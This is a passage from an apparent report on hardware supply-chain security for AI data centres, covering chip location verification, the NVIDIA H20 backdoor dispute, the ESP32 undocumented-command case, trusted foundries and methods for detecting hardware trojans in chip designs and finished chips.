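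The test also needs a positive control, a case with a known answer. Before the model is present, the testers can open a path on purpose and confirm that their attempts succeed and that the traffic recorder logs them. Without this check, an empty log might only mean that the recorder was not connected. The testers then close the path and repeat the test, and run it again after every change to the network. Each connection should also have a named person responsible for it, particularly where two companies share the work.

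A good result covers only the routes the testers tried, at the time they tried them. It does not rule out a function that stays inactive until it receives a signal, or one that uses a route missing from the list.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

Location checks are the most disputed entry in the inventory, because the government that wants them and the customer whose chips would contain them may be rivals. In May 2025, eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act to stop restricted chips from reaching China. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require makers of AI chips to include a way to verify the chips' location before exporting them.

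Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA at the end of July over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) linked the summons to American efforts on location tracking. The regulators published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such a function, but their question was understandable because American lawmakers were proposing one at the time.

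NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", and PC Gamer quotes its argument that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". NVIDIA knows the chip best, but it also had the most to lose from admitting anything. Its denial deserves some weight but can't replace an outside examination.

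The US government did little to calm suspicions. That same week a senior official told Bloomberg about discussions of "software or physical changes" that would improve tracking. Later in August, Reuters reported on the trackers in AI server shipments. Those devices were separate from the chips, so they aren't evidence that the H20 itself had a tracking function, but they show why a buyer can't rule out tracking by inspecting the chip alone.

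The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a reprint of a December 2025 Reuters report, describes an optional NVIDIA program that customers could install to monitor their processors and that could also indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA calls it Fleet Intelligence.

The chip industry continued to oppose the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. NVIDIA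 did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that checking location by software was "technically feasible to develop". The company's later actions are stronger evidence. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there. According to the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee three days later that the tool helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company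 could stop smuggling alone.

A location check can therefore work, but we don't yet know how well it works against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

The bill has not become law. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows the location of chips to be established by site inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Inspections matter most to an isolated laboratory. According to another page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, periodic on-site audits would protect offline deployments from having to connect.

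Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would be much like the kill switch that NVIDIA says its chips don't have, except that it would be publicly known. An air-gapped site would need some way to renew its licence offline.

### What the chip does and what timing reveals

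Much of this argument fails to distinguish what a chip can do by itself from what someone can learn once it is on a network. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* points out that NVIDIA's location-tracking tool does not use GPS. The chip's role is to identify itself. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can sign messages with a built-in secret key, as part of a set of security features called confidential computing.

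In rough outline, a timing-based check starts with a server at a known location sending the GPU a fresh random number. Software on the host passes the number to the GPU, which signs it, and the host returns the signed answer over the network. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the answer took.

The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers in *t* milliseconds can be at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

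A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network or an owner who wants to hide the chip's location can add delay. Timing can therefore show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. Cables also take indirect routes, which makes the estimate less precise. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expected the method to identify the country a chip is in.

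None of this requires a special chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes a prototype that located an NVIDIA H100 using only readily available software. A small team of general software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks. The H100 came out years earlier, so the same method could in principle locate chips that NVIDIA has already sold.

PC Gamer points out that almost any hardware that contacts an outside server could be located in a similar way. This matters for an inventory because even an ordinary update request reveals something about where the machine is. Uninstalling the location program while leaving telemetry running therefore doesn't keep the location secret.

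Disconnecting the machine from the network stops all of this communication, because the GPU's signed messages can no longer reach anyone outside. To report its location from inside an air-gapped building, the GPU would need its own transmitter, which an examiner can look for in the hardware. For a cloud company that has to run the location check, the check is a permanent exception to disconnection, so it belongs on the list of known connections, along with the server it contacts and the amount of data it normally sends.

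### Undocumented feature, vulnerability or backdoor

An inventory check will sometimes find a function that no manual mentions. People tend to call such a function a backdoor straight away, as happened in 2025 with the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip from the Shanghai company Espressif. Many sensors, smart plugs and other small devices contain this chip, so a data centre could easily have some in its building equipment.

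On 6 March 2025, researchers from the Spanish security company Tarlogic told a conference in Madrid that they had found 29 undocumented commands in the Bluetooth system of a chip made by Espressif. The commands could read and change the chip's memory, among other things. Tarlogic called them a backdoor, and news sites repeated the word. Espressif replied that they were debugging commands for its own tests, and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet. It promised an update to remove access to them. Xeno Kovah, a security researcher, objected that Bluetooth chips from other makers have similar private commands. Within days, Tarlogic said "hidden feature" was a better description.

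An undocumented feature is a function that the maker built but didn't describe to customers. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the owner hasn't allowed. A backdoor is a way around a device's protections that someone installed on purpose and concealed from the owner. One function can be more than one of these. For example, a forgotten test command is a vulnerability if an outsider can use it to get past a protection, but it is a backdoor only if someone meant it to be used that way.

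The ESP32 commands were undocumented, and they are listed as CVE-2025-27840 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. How much they help an attacker depends on the device, because the attacker must already control the software that talks to the chip. In a device that runs all its software on the ESP32, the attacker then has little left to gain. Where the ESP32 serves as the radio for a separate processor, an attacker who has taken over that processor could use the commands to take over the radio as well. "Backdoor" was the wrong word, because there was no evidence that Espressif intended the commands to be used this way.

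Intent is the hardest thing to establish, as the argument over the ProASIC3's test interface showed. Examiners can make more progress by asking who can reach the function, from where, and what it lets them do. If a company finds an ESP32 in a cooling sensor beside its servers, the 29 commands matter much less than the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that Espressif advertises.

PC Gamer thought it debatable whether NVIDIA's location tool would count as a backdoor. By the definition above it doesn't, because NVIDIA has announced it and the customer installs it, though some customers now have to install it. If NVIDIA had secretly built location reporting into the H20, that would be a hidden communication function.

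Whether the maker hid a function deliberately or forgot to document it makes little difference to the immediate response. The owner adds the function to the inventory, disables it if possible, and tests the result. Intent matters more when the owner next buys equipment, because a maker that deliberately hid a means of access may well do so again, while one that forgot to describe a test command can correct its manual.

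## Buying from trusted factories

An owner can unplug connections that the maker has declared, but an inventory will not reveal a function hidden inside a chip. Owners can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who makes their chips. The US military has done this for more than twenty years, and its experience shows what an AI company could gain from doing the same.

### What a trusted factory controls

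Using a trusted factory limits who can touch a chip, but it does not involve examining the chip. Testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Mak (2015) said in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that the Defense Department establishes trust by assessing the people and processes behind a chip, from design to distribution. Suppliers must get security clearances for their sites and staff.

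A rough calculation shows why buying from a trusted factory helps. Suppose 1,000 people at an ordinary foundry could alter a mask, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1%. If a trusted site cuts the number of people to 50, and vetting cuts each person's chance to 1 in 500,000, the total falls a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. But nobody knows the real numbers. Vetting can also fail, as it did with Edward Snowden, who had a security clearance when he leaked classified documents, and a buyer couldn't tell from a finished chip whether it had worked.

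A trusted foundry would also build any backdoor that the designer had put in the layout file. Some of its precautions protect the secrecy of the design rather than the buyer. Aviation Today (2023) describes the US programme as an addition to a commercial production line that guards against the disclosure of classified information, but a company buying a standard GPU has no classified design to protect.

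Whether a factory counts as trusted also depends on who is judging it. An American AI company may trust a factory more because the US government has cleared its staff, but a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would probably consider that factory the most likely place for tampering.

### The Pentagon's arrangement with IBM

The NSA once had its own chip factory, but it became obsolete and was too expensive to keep up to date. In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme the next year and signed a contract with IBM.

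The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that chip production was moving abroad, giving adversaries an opportunity to insert trojans. It concluded that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find unwanted changes. Better imaging has since weakened that argument for chips that an examiner is free to destroy.

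Under the IBM contract, according to the board, the government paid in advance for a fixed amount of production each year and lost whatever it didn't use. It could renew the contract annually for up to ten years, and IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process. IBM applied "accountability controls" to ensure that it made parts as expected. The number of staff who needed clearances depended on how automated the plant was.

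Buying from a trusted factory was far cheaper than owning one. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) put the programme's cost at $30 million to $44 million a year. According to Mak, a leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. But a small customer has little influence, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the military accounted for only 1–2% of the world's chip demand, spread over at least 50 to 60 new critical designs a year.

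In 2006 the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, began accrediting other suppliers. There were 64 by August 2014, but only IBM and 15 others could manufacture chips. Accreditation also covers design, packaging and testing, which is why the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer. A 2012 policy required critical custom chips to come from trusted suppliers, according to a 2016 workshop report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Industry officials told GAO that they had made little use of suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others lacked IBM's technology.

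IBM then left the business, completing the transfer of its chip factories in July 2015 to GlobalFoundries, a company based in the United States but owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Mak told Congress that October that no near-term alternative existed. She criticised the Pentagon for relying on a single source a decade after the Defense Science Board had urged it to plan ahead. The Pentagon's strategy had dealt with preventing malicious circuits and protecting secrets, but not with the possible loss of the supplier.

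### Falling behind the leading edge

GlobalFoundries kept the work and now has accredited factories in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, according to its *From Fab to the Field*. In 2023 it won another ten-year contract, the third in the series that began with IBM. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports that the company's top level of accreditation is one of several levels of protection it offers.

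The difficulty with trusted factories is their manufacturing technology. Foundries name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, though the names no longer match any physical dimension. In 2015, GAO still classed any process at 90 nanometres or below as leading-edge, although new phones that year contained 14- and 16-nanometre chips.

The trusted factories available to the Pentagon have lagged behind those that make leading AI chips. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the Pentagon would have had to start work around 2018 to build its own AI supercomputer, and its security rules would have restricted any custom chips to a 90-nanometre process, the best that the programme then supported. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) put the limit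 at 32 nanometres, so the Academies may have overstated the gap. But both limits were well behind the 12-nanometre process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC used for NVIDIA's leading GPU of 2017.

GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, and its most advanced process is about 12 nanometres. TSMC makes the Rubin GPU on a 3-nanometre process. NVIDIA's 2017 GPU, made on a 12-nanometre process, had about 21 billion transistors on a chip close to the largest that the equipment could print. Matching Rubin's 336 billion transistors would take 16 such chips, which would use far more power.

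Economics explains most of the gap. The National Academies note that developing a modern chip can cost up to a billion dollars and that even an order of 100,000 units is too small to justify that cost. Leading chip companies sometimes avoid defence work. Fortune (2024) adds that trusted suppliers often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or earn a return on its orders.

AI companies have much more bargaining power than the Pentagon, because a single cluster can contain 200,000 GPUs. They might be able to persuade a foundry to adopt tighter controls, which the Pentagon could not. But they would need to pay for the controls and probably act together, since most buy finished products from NVIDIA rather than ordering from the foundry.

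### Measuring assurance instead

A second Defense Science Board task force reported in 2017 that the Pentagon could not afford to own a trusted foundry, according to Circuits Assembly, and recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy "that does not rely exclusively on trust". Merritt reported that year that officials hoped to make any foundry usable for classified chips by 2019.

The resulting approach, Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, replaces a yes-or-no judgement about a factory with evidence about a particular part. The evidence might include a record of every change to the design, a search of the design files for trojans, and a comparison of images of sample chips with the layout. It is much closer to what an AI company needs because in principle it works at any foundry.

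Progress has been slow. The National Academies found in 2024 that the Pentagon was three years behind a legal requirement to set the new security standards. They also describe a billion-dollar Air Force project for jam-resistant satellite navigation whose engineers finished the design quickly but spent years getting through the rules on where it could be made. As of 2026, accredited factories remain in use alongside the newer approach.

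Much of the underlying research came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its TRUST programme, which began in 2007, funded research into finding malicious changes in chips. Its SHIELD programme, started in 2014, aimed to put an authentication chip, a tenth of a millimetre across and costing less than a cent, inside the package of an ordinary component. This would let a buyer detect a counterfeit or swapped part, but not a trojan in a genuine part.

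A later programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), aimed to build protections into chips automatically during design. It could help with accelerators only if the designer adopted it. Lok Yan, whose work at DARPA included AISS, told a 2024 NIST workshop that a security measurement is meaningful only for a specified asset, use and threat, and that designers have to repeat it as threats change (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*). A buyer should therefore be wary of any single "trust score" for a chip.

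The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, tried a compromise called split manufacturing. One foundry makes the transistors, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers of wiring, so the foundry never sees the whole circuit. For a 3-nanometre accelerator, the trusted factory would have to match the foundry's wafers very precisely, and few companies could do that.

### Secure Enclave

The main US attempt to bring secure production back to the leading edge is Secure Enclave, a programme at Intel. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that it would create production capacity specifically for military needs. The programme covers design, manufacture and advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*.

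Fortune reported that the Pentagon withdrew its $2.5 billion share of the programme's funding in February 2024, and Congress passed the whole cost to the Commerce Department. In August 2025 the government put the award, by then $3.2 billion, toward a larger purchase of Intel shares. Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the programme.

Intel releases those shares from escrow as the government pays it for Secure Enclave work, so the releases give outsiders a rough measure of progress. Intel reported releasing 13 million shares in the first half of 2026, with 143 million remaining at the end of June. At that pace, releasing the rest would take another five and a half years.

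The technology is further along. In July 2026, Intel (2026) announced that RAMP-C was complete. In this related programme, commercial and defence companies designed and tested prototypes on Intel's advanced 18A process, and customers can now move to production in Secure Enclave. NVIDIA ran test chips under RAMP-C and later bought $5 billion of Intel stock, but Tom's Hardware notes that the deal includes no commitment to make NVIDIA chips at Intel.

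In November, Intel's chief executive said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A but didn't name the customer. The customer will use a variant called 18A-P, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). If an accelerator designer moved to Intel, its chips would come from an American factory close to the leading edge, but they wouldn't automatically get the controls of Secure Enclave, which exists to serve the government.

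### Where accelerators come from

TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, including those of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Even Intel used TSMC for its Gaudi 3. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC. The table shows the production of an NVIDIA GPU from wafer to rack.

| Step | Main locations | US or allied production |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chip | Taiwan (TSMC) | TSMC's Arizona factory began producing NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, in 2025 |
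| Stacked memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); Taiwan and Japan (Micron) | Already mostly in allied countries; SK Hynix plans a packaging plant in Indiana for 2028 |
| Packaging | Taiwan (TSMC and partners) | Amkor plans to open an Arizona plant in 2028; Intel has its own technology |
| Boards, trays and racks | Taiwan, China, Mexico and the United States (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron) | Foxconn and Wistron announced Texas plants for NVIDIA systems in 2025 |
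| Power supplies, fans, cables and transceivers | Many countries, including China | Varies by part |

US and allied factories could therefore cover most of the valuable steps, if Taiwan counts as an ally. But a factory in a friendly country isn't necessarily a trusted factory in the Pentagon's sense. TSMC's Arizona plant is under American law and easier for American counterintelligence to reach, but it is a commercial factory, and its NVIDIA chips initially had to cross the ocean to Taiwan for packaging and then cross it again to return.

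Packaging is the weakest point in the American plans. GAO reported in 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its national packaging programme. Rojas describes an expanded deal for Microsoft to use Intel's packaging technology, which gives one large buyer an alternative to TSMC.

A buyer who investigates only the GPU will miss a second complex chip, the base die under each memory stack. This logic chip handles all the data going in and out of the stack, including the model's weights, and has its own designers and factory. For the memory generation that Rubin uses, SK Hynix has TSMC make the base die.

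None of this requires an accredited supplier, and AI companies generally can't use one. Thiergart and colleagues note that the Trusted Foundry program is closed to private companies unless they are working on a government contract. They suggest it could still be useful for some components if the government cooperates.

Trusted production is scarce, and it is probably best used for small security devices rather than accelerators. A device that limits outgoing traffic to a few kilobits per second doesn't need a 3-nanometre chip, so an accredited factory could make it using a mature process. If that device works and nothing bypasses it, a trojan in the accelerator can't get the model weights out quickly.

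### What a private buyer can do instead

A company that can't use a trusted factory can still try to make tampering harder. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using diverse suppliers, vetting developers and keeping a list of suppliers ranked by how critical their parts are. They also recommend contracts that pass security requirements on to subcontractors, and checks on suppliers as far removed as fourth and fifth parties. The buyer of a rack with parts from more than 350 factories will have to concentrate on the parts that handle data, such as the accelerators, memory, network cards, storage drives, management controllers and transceivers.

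Supplier diversity can help or hurt, depending on how the buyer combines the products. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different companies, in series, on every link between sites. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.25%. But if a company splits its accelerators between two brands and stores the weights on both, a backdoor in either brand is enough to leak them, and the same 5% risk per brand gives a 9.75% chance of at least one backdoor. The two brands' risks also aren't independent if TSMC makes both.

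Buying anonymously is another option. The Defense Science Board judged commercial parts less risky when the seller doesn't know they are going into a military system. A laboratory that needs three servers for an isolated experiment could buy them from ordinary stock through a reseller, and choose at random which of several to use. This would protect cheaply and effectively against tampering aimed at that laboratory, but not against a trojan in every chip of that model. A company ordering thousands of racks months in advance can't stay anonymous.

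An AI company can screen the people who receive, install and repair its machines, but it has little control over who works at TSMC or SK Hynix. Thiergart and colleagues want chip developers to undergo the same graded screening as an AI company's own staff. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government involvement.

Chain-of-custody records are more practical. They list every company and carrier that has held a machine, with serial numbers, dates and the condition of its seals at each handover. Ideally the sender sends photographs of the seals separately, so that someone who intercepts the parcel can't replace the photographs along with the seals. If an accelerator has a built-in secret key, the buyer can also use it to confirm that the chip that arrived is the one that left the factory.

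These records address the best-documented hardware attack, interception in transit. Even an incomplete record can help, because the buyer can first open the machines whose records have a gap, such as two unexplained days. Intel runs an initiative to give customers provenance data for their components, but an Intel engineer told the NIST workshop that the industry has no standard way even to describe the stages of a chip's supply chain. A buyer will probably have to piece together records in several formats as a result.

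Custody records are also only as reliable as the companies that keep them. Even perfect records would not have exposed the sabotage of Hezbollah's pagers, because the attacker controlled production. The records can show that nobody altered a machine after it left the factory, but a buyer has to test the hardware to find out whether it was already compromised.

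## Testing chip designs and finished chips without taking them apart

Before a chip is manufactured, examiners can search its design files for hidden malicious logic added by an engineer or outside supplier. They can then measure the finished chip to find out whether the foundry built anything that isn't in the design. Neither check can replace the other, because each misses changes made at the other stage.

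Examiners searching a chip design need its source code, which engineers write in a language such as Verilog, or its netlist, the list of cells and connecting wires that software generates from the code. To test a finished chip, they need the chip, equipment to run it, and usually the design or a golden reference.

The designer has nearly all of this. A company that buys Rubin GPUs gets the chips, the software that runs them and some manuals, but normally no source code, netlist or layout file, and no chip that anyone has shown to be clean. Google and other companies that design their own accelerators are better placed, although they may license circuit blocks from outside firms. Everyone else can search an accelerator's design only if the designer cooperates, for example by letting outside examiners work on its premises.

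### Reviewing and proving a design

The most direct method is for engineers to read the code, compare it with the specification and ask what each part is for. Language models can speed this up. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated workflow that examined one module of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, a small accelerator whose source code NVIDIA has published. The module receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the chip. The workflow listed what needed protection, identified a possible threat, wrote tests and ran them in simulation. The module accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender was authorised, and forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the chip.

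This weakness matters only if an untrusted sender can reach the module in a complete system, and it isn't a trojan. But a reviewer can find this kind of weakness in source code, while a customer is unlikely to find it in a manual. NVIDIA has not published the source code of its data-centre GPUs.

A formal information-flow check tries to prove that particular data can't reach a particular place. The examiners label some data as secret, such as an encryption key, and list the outputs it must never affect. Software then tracks the label through the design's gates, which are its elementary logic circuits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If one input is secret and the other is a public 1, the output equals the secret, so the label passes through. If the public input is 0, the output is always 0, so the label stops there. The design passes if the listed outputs stay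 the same for every possible value of the secret.

This suits encryption keys, which should never leave the chip. Model weights are harder because every answer from the model depends on them, so they are supposed to affect what leaves. The examiners would have to allow the declared route and prove that no other exists, and their proof wouldn't rule out misuse of the declared route.

Large circuits are also hard to verify formally, because a circuit with *n* one-bit memory elements can be in up to 2ⁿ states. With 300 elements, that is more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification software has ways to avoid checking the states one by one, but *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) still lists this growth in the number of states among the main limits of formal methods. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) adds that proving a design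 free of trojans requires a specification of everything the circuit is allowed to do, which is feasible only for restricted kinds of design. The most realistic use of formal methods is to prove narrow claims about small, important blocks, such as the one that stores the keys.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Nobody can read or formally verify an entire accelerator, so many researchers train software to recognise trojans. One common tool is a graph neural network, which treats a circuit as a set of points joined by links. The network repeatedly combines information about each point with information about its neighbours, and learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany a trojan. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 98.66% (the share of alarms that were real) and a recall of 92.30% (the share of trojans found). But only two of the 11 designs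 in the test set were clean, which is far too few to establish how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

Language models can look for trojans directly in a chip design's source code. PEARL, a system from the University of Missouri, gives a general-purpose language model at most a few examples, then asks whether a piece of Verilog contains a trojan and why. It needs no golden reference. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL was up to 97% accurate with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% accurate with the open model DeepSeek-V2. Because PEARL reads design code, it can't detect anything a foundry adds, although TechRadar describes trojans as changes made during manufacturing.

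A detector with 97% accuracy can also produce mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 circuit blocks contain a trojan, and the detector correctly classifies 97% of infected blocks and 97% of clean ones. It will find 97 of the trojans but raise 2,997 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms will be real.

The mix of designs in a test can also inflate a detector's score. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 insert trojans into about 4,000 clean designs and trained a detector on the results. It scored 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It also ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were, and the real trojan lines consistently came in the top 3–5%. However, about 80% of the designs were infected, so a program that called every design infected would have been about 80% accurate, with an F1 score of about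 0.89. One of the older graph-based detectors in the comparison did no better, with 80% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.88, and another was only 27% accurate. GPT-4o reached 94% accuracy without any special training.

Detection scores can also fall when the code changes. Faruque and colleagues report that language models detected trojans perfectly at first, but some did worse after the researchers altered the code. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an automated system whose trojans evaded graph-based detectors 83% of the time.

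### From small benchmarks to billions of transistors

Much of this research relies on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He et al., 2017) presented a suite of such circuits so that researchers could compare their methods on the same examples. These examples were invented because researchers had no real trojans to study.

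Many of the TrustHUB benchmarks are poor substitutes for real hardware trojans. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, studied 83 of them and concluded that only three were actual hardware trojans, meaning that they worked as specified, did harm, escaped the notice of an engineer using the design, and remained after software turned the code into a circuit. Much of the malicious code can't be turned into hardware, and one design containing a trojan comes with five extra files that an engineer might notice immediately. A detector that finds the benchmark trojans might still miss one made by a competent attacker.

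Trust-Hub also contains several versions of the same circuits, so a detector may be trained and tested on nearly identical circuits. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores, using 49,124 gates from 16 netlists. A detector based on decision trees had an F1 score of 0.914 when the training and test gates came from the same pool. The score fell to 0.636 when one complete netlist was held back for testing, and to 0.460 when every version of a circuit was held back. In that last test, the detector found only 7% of the trojan gates in one type of circuit. The researchers caution that five types of circuit are too few for a general estimate. Still, an accelerator differs from the training circuits much more than they differ from one another.

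*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) offers a new benchmark that mixes clean and infected circuits, and three existing detectors mislabelled many of them.

False alarms become the main obstacle in designs as large as an AI accelerator. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) tested detectors on 11,392 gates, 72 of which belonged to trojans. Its XGBoost detector, which combines many decision trees, found 50 of the 72 and raised 54 false alarms. An engineer could probably check those in a few days. In a design with 10 billion gates, a conservative estimate for a chip with 336 billion transistors, the same rate would produce 47 million false alarms. At one minute each, checking them would take one engineer about 400 years of full-time work.

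The table applies the rates that Whitten and colleagues report to a design of that size. Their figures for SALTY, a graph-based detector, come from a paper that used a different test, so that row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Detector | Trojan gates found | False alarms per 1,000 gates | False alarms in 10 billion gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 53% | 2.37 | 24 million |
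| XGBoost | 69% | 4.74 | 47 million |
| SALTY | 98% | 18.6 | 186 million |
| Support vector machine | 71% | 35.0 | 350 million |

Whitten and colleagues split their data at random, so gates from the same circuit could appear in both training and testing. The three detectors they tested themselves would therefore probably do worse on a new design.

Popryho and colleagues' software needs no labelled examples. It learns which connections are common in the design under test and ranks every gate by how unusual its connections are. Their largest netlist had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of them in trojans. An engineer who inspected the top-ranked 10% would find 90% of the trojan nodes, but would have to inspect about 6,400 nodes for each trojan node found. Ordinary circuits for testing a chip or saving power can also look unusual, so engineers would need to filter those out first.

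The software's computing time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the design, so running it on billions of gates seems feasible, but inspecting a tenth of those gates by hand does not. A designer could still use the ranking to decide where to look first, especially in blocks that came from outside firms and handle keys or outgoing data.

### Protecting a layout from the foundry

A designer who trusts its own files can try to make the layout hard for a foundry to alter. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues organised an exercise to test how well this works. Four competing teams, totalling 23 chip designers, spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Three attackers worked for about 1,080 hours and prepared 36 trojans. Both sides used commercial design software and a model of a 7-nanometre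 process.

The defences made the attackers' work considerably harder, and most attempts failed outright or broke manufacturing rules, but no team kept out every trojan. The attackers later improved their methods and tried all 36 trojans again on three teams' layouts. Eighteen of those 108 attempts passed every check without manual repair, compared with one when they used their contest methods.

The organisers helped the attackers by telling them which parts of each circuit held sensitive data, and the trojans didn't have to escape detection in a finished chip. But the circuits were tiny compared with an accelerator, so the defenders could give them more attention than anyone could give to billions of cells. A designer who has protected a layout therefore still has to check the chips that come back from the foundry.

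### Running tests on a finished chip

In a functional test, examiners feed inputs into a chip and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Chip companies already test every chip this way to find broken transistors and wires. But Knechtel and colleagues point out that tests for defects are little help in finding extra logic. An altered chip can pass because everything in the original design may still work.

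Extra logic that is rarely active is especially hard to detect. If it responds to a fraction *p* of random inputs, the chance that *n* random tests activate it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a trillion, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 trillion tests, or 50 minutes at a billion tests per second. When *p* is a million times smaller, reaching the same chance at that speed takes about 95 years. The examiners also have to notice the effect, and a circuit that only copies data might leave the normal outputs unchanged.

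Examiners can choose better tests than random inputs if they know which events inside the chip are rare, but finding that out normally requires the design. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid needing the design, so that buyers of commercial processors could run such tests. They simulated an open-source processor, listed its rare internal events, and had a language model write short programs to cause them. They then ran the programs on two other open-source processors, treating those designs as unknown. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events in one processor (83%) and 86 of 101 in the other (85%).

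This result is promising for a buyer who doesn't have the design. However, the processors were simulated, and the researchers counted the events they caused rather than the number of trojans detected. The method also needs a public design similar to the chip under test, and no open-source chip closely resembles a current NVIDIA GPU.

### Comparing physical fingerprints

Physical measurements can reveal extra circuitry even if it never changes the chip's output. Every added cell draws a little power, slows the signals on any wire it attaches to, and gives off a weak electromagnetic field when it switches.

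To use these effects, examiners run the same program on many chips and record the power, timing or emissions of each. They then take a few of the chips apart to confirm that they match the design. The recordings from those chips become the golden reference and show how much clean chips normally differ. The examiners flag any other chip whose recordings fall outside that range. Researchers at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute introduced this approach in 2007. In simulations, they could detect trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the main circuit.

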